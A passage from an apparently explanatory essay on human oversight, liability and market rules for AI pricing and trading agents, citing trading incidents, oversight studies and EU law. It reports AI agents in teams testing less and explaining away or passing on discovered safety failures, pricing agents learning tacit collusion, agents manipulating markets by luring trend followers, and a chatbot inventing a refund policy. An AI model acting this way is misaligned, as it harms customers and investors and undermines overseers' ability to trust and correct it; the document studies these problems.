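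*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes a similar test with four conditions: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The list of five separates seeing from understanding because a warning can reach someone who cannot interpret it. It also includes time as a separate condition because market agents can do most of their damage in minutes.

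Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that a badly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. For market agents, it also matters whose harm is counted. A risk department that tracks only the deployer's losses could appear effective by this standard while customers overpay.

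### Automation bias, the moral crumple zone and real authority

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes *automation bias* as the tendency to defer to a machine even when one has the information to spot its mistake. This bias is one way the second condition can fail. A supervisor without it can still be nominal, for example if they have six seconds per decision or a bonus that depends on the agent's profit.

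Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a situation in which blame falls on a person who had little control over what a machine did. *Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) applies the term to people who use AI agents. Nominal supervisors often end up in this situation because their names are on the approval log. But the term concerns blame after the harm, and some harm, such as an overcharge of 3 pence a day that nobody notices, never leads to blame.

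In a 1997 paper, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss can spend effort to find out which project is best. A boss who has not done so usually does best to accept a better-informed subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are close enough. The more a boss has to oversee, the more often the boss accepts proposals this way.

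Suppose an agent picks the most profitable price 95% of the time, and a supervisor who has not studied the market would do so 60% of the time. Overruling the agent on a hunch would usually be a mistake. Rubber-stamping works for the deployer because the agent is designed to pursue the deployer's profit, but that goal does not include customers' interest in lower prices. Nominal supervision can therefore make sense for a firm while leaving outsiders unprotected.

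### What a review is worth

Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful. Reviewing an action costs £1 of a supervisor's time, and review catches half of the harmful actions. Each harmful action costs the deployer £200 and other people £20,000.

A review is worth 1/1,000 × 1/2 × £200, or 10p, to the deployer and about £10 to society. A deployer that weighs only its own costs will skip the review, even though society's benefit is ten times the cost of reviewing. The harmful action would have to cost the deployer at least £2,000 for the review to be worth its cost to the deployer.

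Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Worth of a review to the deployer | Worth to everyone, including the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10p | £10.10 |
| Review catches only 5% of harmful actions | 1p | £1.01 |
| A filter picks out the riskiest 1% of actions, which include 80% of the harmful ones | £8 | £808 |
| The harmful action earns the deployer £200 instead of costing it £200 | −10p | £9.90 |

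The filter makes review worthwhile even for the deployer, because 8% of the actions it selects for review are harmful. But a deployer will usually build its filter around losses it already knows about, such as absurdly large orders. Such a filter would not flag a price that slightly overcharges customers.

The last row fits overcharging better than the first row does, because a deployer that profits from the harm would turn down even a free review.

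These numbers are invented, and they leave out one benefit of review. A deployer who catches a mistake may then fix the agent. If each catch also prevented 20 repeats, a review would be worth £2.10 to the deployer and would pay for itself. This gives deployers a reason to check a new agent closely and stop once it seems reliable. That approach works better for an agent that makes mistakes at the start than for one that slowly learns to keep prices high.

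### Forty-two hours of checking

If a retailer's agent makes 5,000 price changes a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take about 42 hours, or more than five people working eight-hour days. A single supervisor working eight hours would have less than six seconds for each change, which supports Breeden's doubts about human checking.

The supervisor could instead check a random sample of 100 changes, which would take 50 minutes. But if five of the day's 5,000 changes are harmful, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

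Sampling works much better when the agent makes the same mistake everywhere. If it has raised every price by 5%, a supervisor can detect the increase from any hundred prices, given something to compare them with. Volume therefore explains why supervisors miss isolated errors, but it does little to excuse missing a pattern that lasts for months.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital's $460 million loss came from a server that still held old code, called Power Peg. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from about 8:01 a.m. a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 automated emails, each naming the order router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so there was time to find the fault. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

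When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their main risk screen did not show the limits, raised no automatic alarms and could not stop orders. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they had come from.

The technology team then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. It removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those as well. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

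The first condition failed before the market opened and the second failed afterwards. Staff had the power to disconnect and a strong reason to use it, because the firm was losing about $10 million a minute, but they had no procedure for doing so.

Knight bore most of the cost. The loss pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some investors got worse prices as a result, and others got better ones. The SEC did not estimate how much the investors who got worse prices lost.

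Less than a year earlier, another Knight system had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million by generating live quotes from test data. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a single figure, which showed the expected −58,000,000 because a data feed was down and the system had used −1 as the price of a unit.

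A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only 18 were visible without scrolling. One click overrode every warning that traders were allowed to override. *Hard blocks*, which traders cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the orders. A final box showed the total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

An execution algorithm then began to sell the shares in small pieces, as instructed. Because of staff leave, the team that normally watched such orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trade. That desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When European shares fell, it phoned around the firm and checked the newswires to find out why. A third team's monitoring system filtered out nearly all the alerts, and the team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trade ended.

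The trader was the first to notice, after 11 minutes, when a risk screen showed a large and growing bet against European shares where the trader expected the opposite. It took the trader several attempts and another three minutes to cancel the order. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%.

Here the warnings reached the right person, but in a form that hid their meaning. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, criticises how easily traders could click through the warnings. Citigroup lost $48 million and paid fines of about £62 million. Investors who sold during those minutes also lost money, mostly to their buyers, and neither notice estimates how much.

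The trader wanted to stop the order as soon as the mistake was clear, but it is less certain that the firm had wanted good controls badly enough. Its New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. London added one 11 days after the incident, although the PRA had repeatedly criticised the London firm's trading controls from 2018.

| Condition | Knight | Citigroup | Shop whose agent has learned to keep prices high |
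|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the harm | Not before the opening | After 11 minutes | Sees prices, but not the competitive price |
| Understands it | No | Not at first | Probably not |
| Has time | 90 minutes, then very little | Very little | Months |
| Has the power | Yes, but no procedure | Yes, after several attempts | Yes |
| Wants to act | Yes | Yes | No, because a lower price reduces profit |
| Who bears the loss | Mostly Knight | Citigroup and investors who sold in the dip | Customers |

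Both failures happened where the firm itself stood to lose a great deal, so supervision should have been at its best. The record is so detailed because a sudden, huge loss attracts investigators, who usually do not look into a shop that overcharges for a year.

### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

The assumption that review catches half of harmful actions may be generous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. With a 5% catch rate, a review in the worked example is barely worth its £1 cost, even to society.

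The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also published the result to explain why its coding agent would rely on an automated check by default instead of asking the user. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were harmful. Users' 39% rejection rate for the agent's plans is more revealing. A plan describes in words what the agent intends to do, while a single command may show almost nothing about its effects.

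*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same problem among 290 reports on agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent's request for approval did not show what the command would do. Similarly, a request to raise a price from £20.00 to £21.50 does not show how rivals will respond.

Deployers should also be careful about treating past approvals as evidence that an agent is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues from research with software practitioners that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

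People did better in a shorter test. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action let through about 40% of those seven, and an automated reviewer let through about 46%. A third group set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting things. They mostly chose "ask me" and let through about 60%, nearly all by approving them when asked. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11 but did not make people more careful with the remaining ones.

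Professional experience does not solve the problem either. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals. Participants chose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some received advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and others from one that ignored both. The researchers told them which kind they had. Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

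In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Only 13 volunteers took part, but there is little other evidence on the fifth condition, and the harm in this study falls on outsiders.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures of success. None of these experiments involved a person supervising a pricing or trading agent. They are good evidence that approval requests wear people out, but weaker evidence of how much a retailer's supervisor would miss.

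### Agents that leave checking to others

If people cannot check 5,000 actions a day, a deployer could have a team of agents check one another. But teams of agents can fail in the same way as people did at Citigroup, where two of the three groups that could have stopped that order did not.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between the two targets.

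Teams of agents gave up more sepsis detection to save money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's software. With the two least capable models, the gap was about 5 points or less. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A deployer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the same team on a different task.

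The researchers used another model to read the transcripts and found *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams tested the finished sepsis program less often, so they discovered less often that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to leave the problem to somebody else or explain it away. After the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempts to fix the problem, the average gap across models shrank from 24 points to 4. The same behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

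Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, helped more. Combining this with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably.

All the models came from Anthropic, and the agents were cooperating inside one organisation. Competing deployers are in a harder position because each supervisor answers for one agent, and nobody at any firm is responsible for the agents' combined effect on the market.

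### Where human supervision works

Supervisors do much better when harm is visible, slow or costly to the deployer. The bookseller who switched off a repricing program could see a $23 million price for a biology book. Citigroup's trader caught the mistake before any of the monitoring teams did, when about $25 billion of orders could still have gone to market. A fully automatic system without the same block might have kept selling all day.

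People can also improve on an algorithm when they have information it lacks. For example, a supervisor who hears that a town has flooded can stop an agent from tripling the price of bottled water there. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a study in which some judges outperformed algorithmic recommendations. In another study it cites, people who received an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people without it, but the algorithm alone did better than both.

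Skilled supervisors may also use their attention differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve fewer individual steps but interrupt it more often. A retailer's supervisor could similarly ignore single price changes and spend an hour a month comparing margins with costs. Gaube and colleagues call this *systemic oversight*, in which people monitor results over time and redesign the system when they find a problem. It largely answers the argument that agents make too many decisions for people to supervise.

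Nominal supervisors may have little incentive to prevent harm to people other than the deployer. Overcharging is slow, but it is hard to see and profitable for the deployer. A trading agent that sells early in a crash may be saving its deployer money. The load from a crawler is obvious to the website's owner but invisible to the crawler's supervisor. In each case, the supervisor could do the job well by the deployer's standards without reducing the harm.

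### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must be made aware of automation bias. *Better together* notes that the main aim is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, does not cover most market agents. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it has one of the uses listed in an annex, such as hiring, credit scoring, or pricing life and health insurance for individuals. The annex does not list setting shop prices, trading shares or ordering supplies, so Article 14 does not normally apply to agents that do these things.

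Where it does apply, it mainly helps with the first four conditions. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants worked on hiring and lending, two areas the Act covers. They knew which AI could discriminate and were free to overrule it, but their pay depended on how well the chosen applicants performed, and a fairer choice earned them nothing extra.

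## Liability for the harm

Liability gives the deployer a financial reason to prevent harm to other people. In the earlier review example, a £1 review was worth only 10p to the deployer, because other people bore almost all of the harm. If a court makes the deployer pay for that harm too, the review is worth £10.10, so the deployer will pay for it. The court doesn't have to know which precaution is best. If a filter or a slower agent would prevent more harm for the money, the deployer has reason to choose that instead.

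Liability works only if somebody notices the harm and brings a case, the law counts the harm as a loss, and the deployer has the money to pay for it. When market agents cause the harm, at least one of these conditions is often not met.

### Care and activity

Under *negligence*, whoever causes harm pays only if they took less than reasonable care. American judges sometimes apply a formula from 1947, under which a firm is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Skipping a £1 review that prevents £10 of harm is therefore negligent. But if supervisors catch only 5% of harmful actions, the review prevents about £1 of harm, and a court could reasonably excuse the deployer for skipping it.

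Under *strict liability*, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that both rules can make people take proper care, but only strict liability also makes them limit how often they do something risky. For example, careful drivers still occasionally hit pedestrians. Under negligence, a careful driver pays nothing for this harm, and so will make even trips of little value. Under strict liability, the driver makes a trip only if it is worth more than the harm it causes on average.

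Suppose a fund can give a trading agent four orders a day, worth 12, 8, 4 and 3 to the fund. Each order causes an average of 10 in harm to the rest of the economy, or 3 if the fund adds price limits, which cost 2 an order. Negligence and strict liability both lead the fund to add the limits. Under negligence, it sends all four orders, because each is worth more than the 2 it spends on limits. Under strict liability, each order costs the fund 5 (2 for the limits and 3 for the harm), so it sends only the first two.

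| Rule | Orders | Value to the fund | Cost of limits | Harm to others | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 4 | 27 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Strict liability | 2 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The argument about activity doesn't directly apply to overcharging, because Shavell assumes competitive markets and sets monopoly power aside. Like the Pigouvian charge discussed earlier, liability for overcharging has to rise with the mark-up rather than with the number of sales.

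Victims can also limit their losses. An investor can do so by setting a minimum price on a stop-loss order or trading less in volatile markets. Shavell proved that no rule for dividing a loss between injurer and victim gives both the right incentives, because that would require each to bear the whole loss. A public fine equal to the loss can make both bear it in full, since the deployer pays the state and the investor receives no compensation, but many people would find that unfair to the investor.

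### When every step looked reasonable

Suppose two shops each buy an agent built on a well-known model, tell it to maximise long-run profit, test it and check a sample of its prices every week. The agents learn to keep the price at 60. A customer who sues for negligence has to say what the shops should have done differently, but each step they took looks like something a careful retailer would do. If the claim fails, customers bear the whole loss of 2,400.

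The customer might do better by challenging the shop's choice of agent. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) compares badly trained AI to a defectively designed product, for which courts weigh the design's risks against its usefulness. In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, agents that worked from summaries at intervals cost less to run than agents that read raw histories every round, and left customers far more of the surplus. A shop that knew this and still chose an agent that read raw histories would struggle to defend its choice, unless the court counted the extra profit as an advantage.

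Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but a court still has to define the harm. An overcharge is harder to identify than a burnt wood because it has to be measured against an estimate of the competitive price. If firms were liable for every price above that estimate, courts would be setting prices, which was Turner's worry about tacit collusion.

Trading errors suit strict liability better. A court can easily check whether Citigroup's London desk had a hard block on the value of a basket, but judging whether a firm should have used a slower algorithm or traded less is much harder. Shavell (2024) argues that strict liability encourages every useful kind of care, including precautions that courts can't police. He also finds that only the United States generally reserves strict liability for uncommon activities. Automated pricing and trading are probably too common to qualify there.

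### How large a fine has to be

At a price of 60, customers lose 2,400 and the two firms gain 1,600. If authorities caught every cartel, a fine of 2,400 would make the firms bear the harm. If they catch one in four, the fine has to be 9,600 so that the firms pay 2,400 on average.

A fine of 6,400 would cancel the expected gain of 1,600, but it would leave the firms indifferent between colluding and competing. An expected fine equal to the harm makes them worse off colluding at any price above the competitive one. With a mark-up of *m*, customers lose 80*m* − *m*²/2 and the firms gain 80*m* − *m*², so this fine leaves the firms *m*²/2 worse off than under competition.

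Now suppose the firms can pay only 5,000. The expected fine is then 1,250, and collusion still leaves them 350 better off. The fine also stops growing once the price passes about 38, so the firms have no reason to stop there and will raise it to 60. Better detection could offset the limit on what they can pay, because collusion becomes unprofitable once authorities catch about one cartel in three.

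| Chance of detection | Fine that matches the harm | Fine that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| 50% | 4,800 | 3,200 |
| 25% | 9,600 | 6,400 |
| 10% | 24,000 | 16,000 |

The law can also limit what firms pay. The EU caps a competition fine at 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover in the previous year. If the example's figures are annual and the firms sell nothing else, their combined turnover is 2,400 and their fines can total at most 240. Customers could claim damages on top of that, though the forty people who stopped buying usually get nothing. In the United States, customers can sue a cartel for three times the overcharge, or 4,800 here. With one cartel in four caught, the expected payment is 1,200, again less than the gain.

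All this assumes that the firms broke the law. If their agents learned to charge 60 without anything a court would call an agreement, the firms normally cannot be fined.

### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose a start-up with £100,000 runs a trading agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing £10 million of harm. A £20,000 safeguard would remove the risk. The expected harm without it is £100,000 a year, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But the start-up can lose no more than its £100,000, so its expected liability is only £1,000 a year and it doesn't buy the safeguard. Stricter liability rules would not help, because the start-up has no more money to lose.

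Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. An insurer that covers the full £10 million would charge the start-up about £100,000 a year without the safeguard and very little with it, so the start-up would spend the £20,000. The insurer would also compensate the victims.

However, the insurer must be able to tell a safe agent from a dangerous one, and it has little history of losses to learn from. If it can't tell them apart, it charges everyone the same premium, and nobody has a reason to buy the safeguard. Premiums could also weaken competition by keeping small firms out of a market. Insurance does little about cartels, because many legal systems do not let firms insure against fines or deliberate wrongdoing.

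Insurance is also less reliable when many deployers use the same model. Fire insurance works because houses mostly burn down at different times. If hundreds of deployers share a model, one flaw could produce hundreds of claims at once and bankrupt the insurer too. Governments could back up the insurers, but taxpayers would then bear part of the cost that insurance was meant to place on deployers.

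### Deployer, developer or both

The argument for making the deployer liable has three premises:

1. The party that can most cheaply prevent harm should pay for it.
2. The deployer sets the agent's goal, chooses its data and decides how often it acts, so it has the most control.
3. The deployer knows enough to use that control well and has enough money to be worth suing.

The second premise is fairly strong for pricing, since changing the data can turn high prices into nearly competitive ones. The third premise is weaker because few British financial firms claim to understand their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and a small bookseller may have few assets.

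Developers often meet the third premise better. They can see failures across many customers, correct a model once for all of them, and in many cases pay large claims. They also have some control over how a model sets prices, since Tran and Yu's audit found that models differ in whether they punish price cuts. But the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer is using it to set prices, and it receives none of the overcharge. If the developer had to insure against cartels, customers who use the model for unrelated tasks, such as writing emails, would also pay more.

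Coase's argument about bargaining also implies that it hardly matters whether victims sue the deployer or the developer, because a liable deployer can demand a safer agent or a promise from the developer to cover its losses. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that such bargaining works well for AI agents, because even developers cannot fully predict what their agents will do. The same difficulty arises in Shavell's restaurant example, where diners know only the average risk of food poisoning. A cleaner restaurant cannot charge more, so no restaurant has a reason to become cleaner. Similarly, deployers that cannot tell safe agents from risky ones will not pay developers extra for safety.

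Herbosch would therefore let victims claim against both developers and deployers. He favours strict liability for developers of complex systems, while the standard for deployers would depend on the circumstances and on what the developer told them. The more a deployer understands about an agent, the larger the deployer's share of the liability. This gives developers a reason to explain their products, but also gives deployers a reason not to learn too much. Courts could reduce that problem by asking what a deployer should have known.

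Herbosch also argues for reducing liability when an agent benefits people who do not pay for it, as AI used in drug research might benefit future patients. Otherwise developers would build too few such systems. He suggests that insurance schemes or subsidies could cover part of the harm so that victims do not bear it. This reasoning gives some support for reducing liability when a trading agent makes prices more accurate, but none when an agent overcharges, because its deployer already collects the benefit.

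The deployer is the better party to hold liable for overcharging because it keeps the profit and chooses the data. If a flaw in a shared model makes many trading agents fail together, the developer should pay a large share of the losses. Making the supervisor pay would only shift the blame to someone who usually controls little and could never cover such losses.

Courts have so far tended to hold deployers liable. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. The advocacy group Better Markets expects that courts will eventually hold firms to something close to strict liability for their agents, although one small refund case is weak evidence for that.

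### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin argue that firms should not owe a lower duty of care when they replace a person with software. The law is sometimes more lenient toward people who meant no harm, partly to avoid deterring them from useful speech or action. Today's software has no freedom to speak or act to protect, so Ayres and Balkin would judge firms by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions.

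Holding an AI agent to the same standard as a human manager closes one gap but does not address learned collusion, because high prices are lawful under that standard when there is no agreement.

Liability for market manipulation is harder to establish, because it often depends on the trader's intent. American securities law forbids trading for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell, and American futures law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it. In a 2021 article, Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl argued that self-learning trading systems could undermine such rules, because the systems are opaque and the rules rely on traditional tests of intent and causation.

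Goldstein describes planning agents that kept buying an asset worth 110 to draw in trend followers. The deployer asked only for profit, and the supervisor may not have known how the agents earned it, so a prosecutor could find nobody who had the forbidden purpose.

If the law presumed that an agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions, this deployer would be liable, but a pension fund whose large, honest order foreseeably pushes up the price could be liable too. The purpose test exists to distinguish the two. A narrower objective test would be whether the trade made sense apart from its effect on other traders. If the agent's own records put an asset's value at 110, buying it at 115 makes sense only if someone else will pay more. This test depends on the agent keeping a readable estimate of value, and a Q-learning agent may have only a table of expected profits.

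Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose that courts use a list of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They think this can achieve the practical effects of legal personhood without granting it to AI systems. Using a list of factors is more flexible than a blanket presumption, but makes rulings harder for a deployer to predict.

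European law relies less on intent. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, regulators can punish trades that give misleading signals or fix an artificial price, even if nobody meant to deceive. Proof of intent matters mainly for criminal charges. In the United States, recklessness is enough under some rules, which could cover a deployer that discovers what its agent is doing and lets it continue. The deployer might still escape liability for the first episode, which gives it a reason not to monitor the agent closely.

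### Harm that no single agent caused

Negligence law usually asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the earlier example, four agents' sales push the price from 98 to 94, one point each. Suppose a pension fund has to sell its shares if the price reaches 95, and loses 400 by doing so. Each deployer can truthfully say that the other three agents would have brought the price to 95 anyway. The usual test would therefore not treat any one of the four as a cause of the loss, even though together they caused it.

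If the fund has to sell only when the price falls to 94, every agent passes the but-for test, because any one of them could have prevented the loss by holding back. Courts can then impose *joint and several liability*, which lets the fund collect the full 400 from any of the four deployers. That deployer can seek contributions from the others. If three of them are bankrupt, the fund can still collect the full amount from the fourth, who then has no one to recover it from.

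Dividing liability among deployers can weaken each one's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose four deployers' agents will together cause a loss of 400, and any one deployer could prevent it by restraining its agent at a cost of 150. Preventing the loss is worthwhile overall, but a deployer that expects to pay a quarter of it would save only 100 by restraining its agent, so none does. Making each deployer pay the full 400 would solve this, but it would collect 1,600 for a loss of 400, and deployers might withdraw useful agents. They would also have to guess which of them should restrain its agent.

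To assign liability for the 2010 flash crash, a court would first have had to work out which of thousands of trading programs contributed significantly to it. Lawsuits are poorly suited to that task. A fee based on how much an agent's trades worsen a market decline might work better, but someone would have to measure that effect.

### Losses too small to sue over

None of the thousand customers in the earlier example will sue over an overcharge of £10.95 a year. A deployer may even count on victims not to challenge the harm. According to Better Markets, families suing the American health insurer UnitedHealth allege that it used an AI model with a 90% error rate to deny care, and that it counted on elderly patients being unable to appeal.

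Class actions combine such claims. The shop faces the full £10,950 if the action includes every customer who does not opt out, but only £219 if customers have to sign up and 2% do. Even the larger sum would not pay for an expert to estimate the competitive price, so class actions work better against national chains than against a single shop. Lawyers may also accept a low settlement to secure their own fees, and many customers never collect their £10.95.

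With a public fine, nobody has to identify the overcharged customers or divide the money among them. The authority can also multiply the fine to account for cases it misses. But customers get nothing back, and the authority has to find the overcharge without complaints to guide it.

### Losses that are only money

Most losses from market agents are *pure economic losses*, meaning that someone loses money without suffering an injury or damage to property. American law has no general duty to avoid causing such losses through carelessness, and product liability law is even more restrictive about compensating them, as Herbosch notes. English and German law are also restrictive, while French law is more open to these claims.

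Courts worry that one careless act could lead to unlimited claims. There is also an economic reason for limiting liability, which is that one person's loss is often another's gain. Suppose a faulty trading agent briefly pushes a share worth 98 down to 94, and investors sell 1,000 shares at that price. They lose 4,000, which the buyers gain. If the lasting waste is 200, making the deployer pay 4,000 would lead it to spend far too much on prevention.

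A cartel is different because the firms themselves receive the transfer. If they pay the full 2,400 after gaining 1,600, they end up 800 worse off, which is the amount their conduct wasted. Firms should therefore pay the whole loss when they keep the gain, and something closer to the net loss when the gain goes to third parties. A general ban on claims for pure economic loss does not distinguish between these cases.

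Legislators have made exceptions in competition law, which lets customers recover overcharges from an illegal cartel, and in securities law, which lets investors recover some losses from fraud. Contract law also helps people who deal directly with the deployer, though a shop does not breach a contract by charging a high price that it displayed.

### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

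The EU has extended strict liability to AI, though mostly for other kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. A developer counts as a manufacturer, as does a firm that sells an agent under its own name or builds one for its own use. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of carelessness and cannot exclude that liability by contract.

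The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against an opaque agent. A manufacturer may have to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. This defence could matter for agents that learn unexpected behaviour.

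But under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use purely for work, and damage to data that they do not use for work at all. The directive specifically excludes pure economic loss.

| Harm from a defective agent | Could the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A buying agent orders the wrong medicine and a patient falls ill | Yes |
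| An agent destroys a customer's family photos | Yes |
| An agent deletes a shop's sales records | No |
| Pricing agents overcharge shoppers | No |
| A saver sells shares cheaply because agents caused a price fall | No |

Customers may also have to pay for their own agents' financial mistakes. JPMorgan warned in October that clients who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

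The directive applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026, so agents already on sale mostly stay under the old rules (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Germany's parliament passed its version in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

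The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made fault and causation easier to prove. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. Reviving the old proposal would do little for overcharged shoppers, because it left national law to decide which losses qualify for compensation, and easier proof does not help shoppers if the law does not recognise their loss.

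## Market rules that limit the harm

The law does not recognise most of the losses that market agents cause shoppers and investors, so liability cannot make deployers pay for them. A market rule applies to every agent before anything goes wrong, so it does not depend on a victim, a lawsuit or proof of fault. But somebody has to decide in advance what to charge for or restrict.

### A charge or a limit

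A regulator can charge for each harmful action and let deployers decide how many are worth the price, or it can limit the action directly. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which is better when the regulator does not know how much the action is worth to the people taking it.

A charge per order can work better than a fixed cap when the regulator can't tell busy days from quiet ones and knows only that they are equally common. Suppose that after trading agents have sent *q* orders, another order is worth 12 − *q* to their deployers on a busy day and 8 − *q* on a quiet day. If each order harms others by 5, the best total is 7 orders on a busy day and 3 on a quiet day. A charge of 5 per order produces those totals. The best fixed cap is 5 orders, which is too low on busy days and too high on quiet ones.

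Suppose the first five orders are harmless, but each further order causes 20 of harm by setting off forced selling. The best number of orders is then 5 on both busy and quiet days, and a cap of 5 achieves it. The best charge is 7, which holds orders to 5 on busy days but cuts them to 1 on quiet days.

| Average loss compared with the best outcome | Best charge | Best cap |
|---|---|---|
| Every order causes 5 of harm | 0 | 2 |
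| No harm up to five orders, then 20 each | 10 | 0 |

Weitzman derived a general formula for cases where the value and harm of one more order change linearly. If the value falls by *v* with each order and the harm rises by *h*, a charge beats a cap by σ²(*v* − *h*)/(2*v*²), where σ² is the variance of the uncertain value. In the first case, *v* is 1, *h* is 0 and σ² is 4, so the charge's advantage is 2. A charge is better when *h* is less than *v*, and a cap is better when *h* is greater.

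A charge works well for the load from crawlers, because each extra page costs a website roughly the same. In 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began testing a system that lets them charge AI crawlers for each page. Limits work well for crashes, but neither charges nor limits work very well for overcharging. A tax on each unit raises a cartel's price further, and an authority has to know the right price to set a cap. Rules for pricing agents therefore mostly govern when agents may change prices, or which sellers customers see.

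### Taxes on trading

In the 1970s James Tobin proposed a small tax on currency trades to discourage short-term speculation, and others have since extended the idea to shares. A 0.1% tax hardly matters to someone who holds a share for ten years, but it drives out a fast trader who earns 0.01% on each trade.

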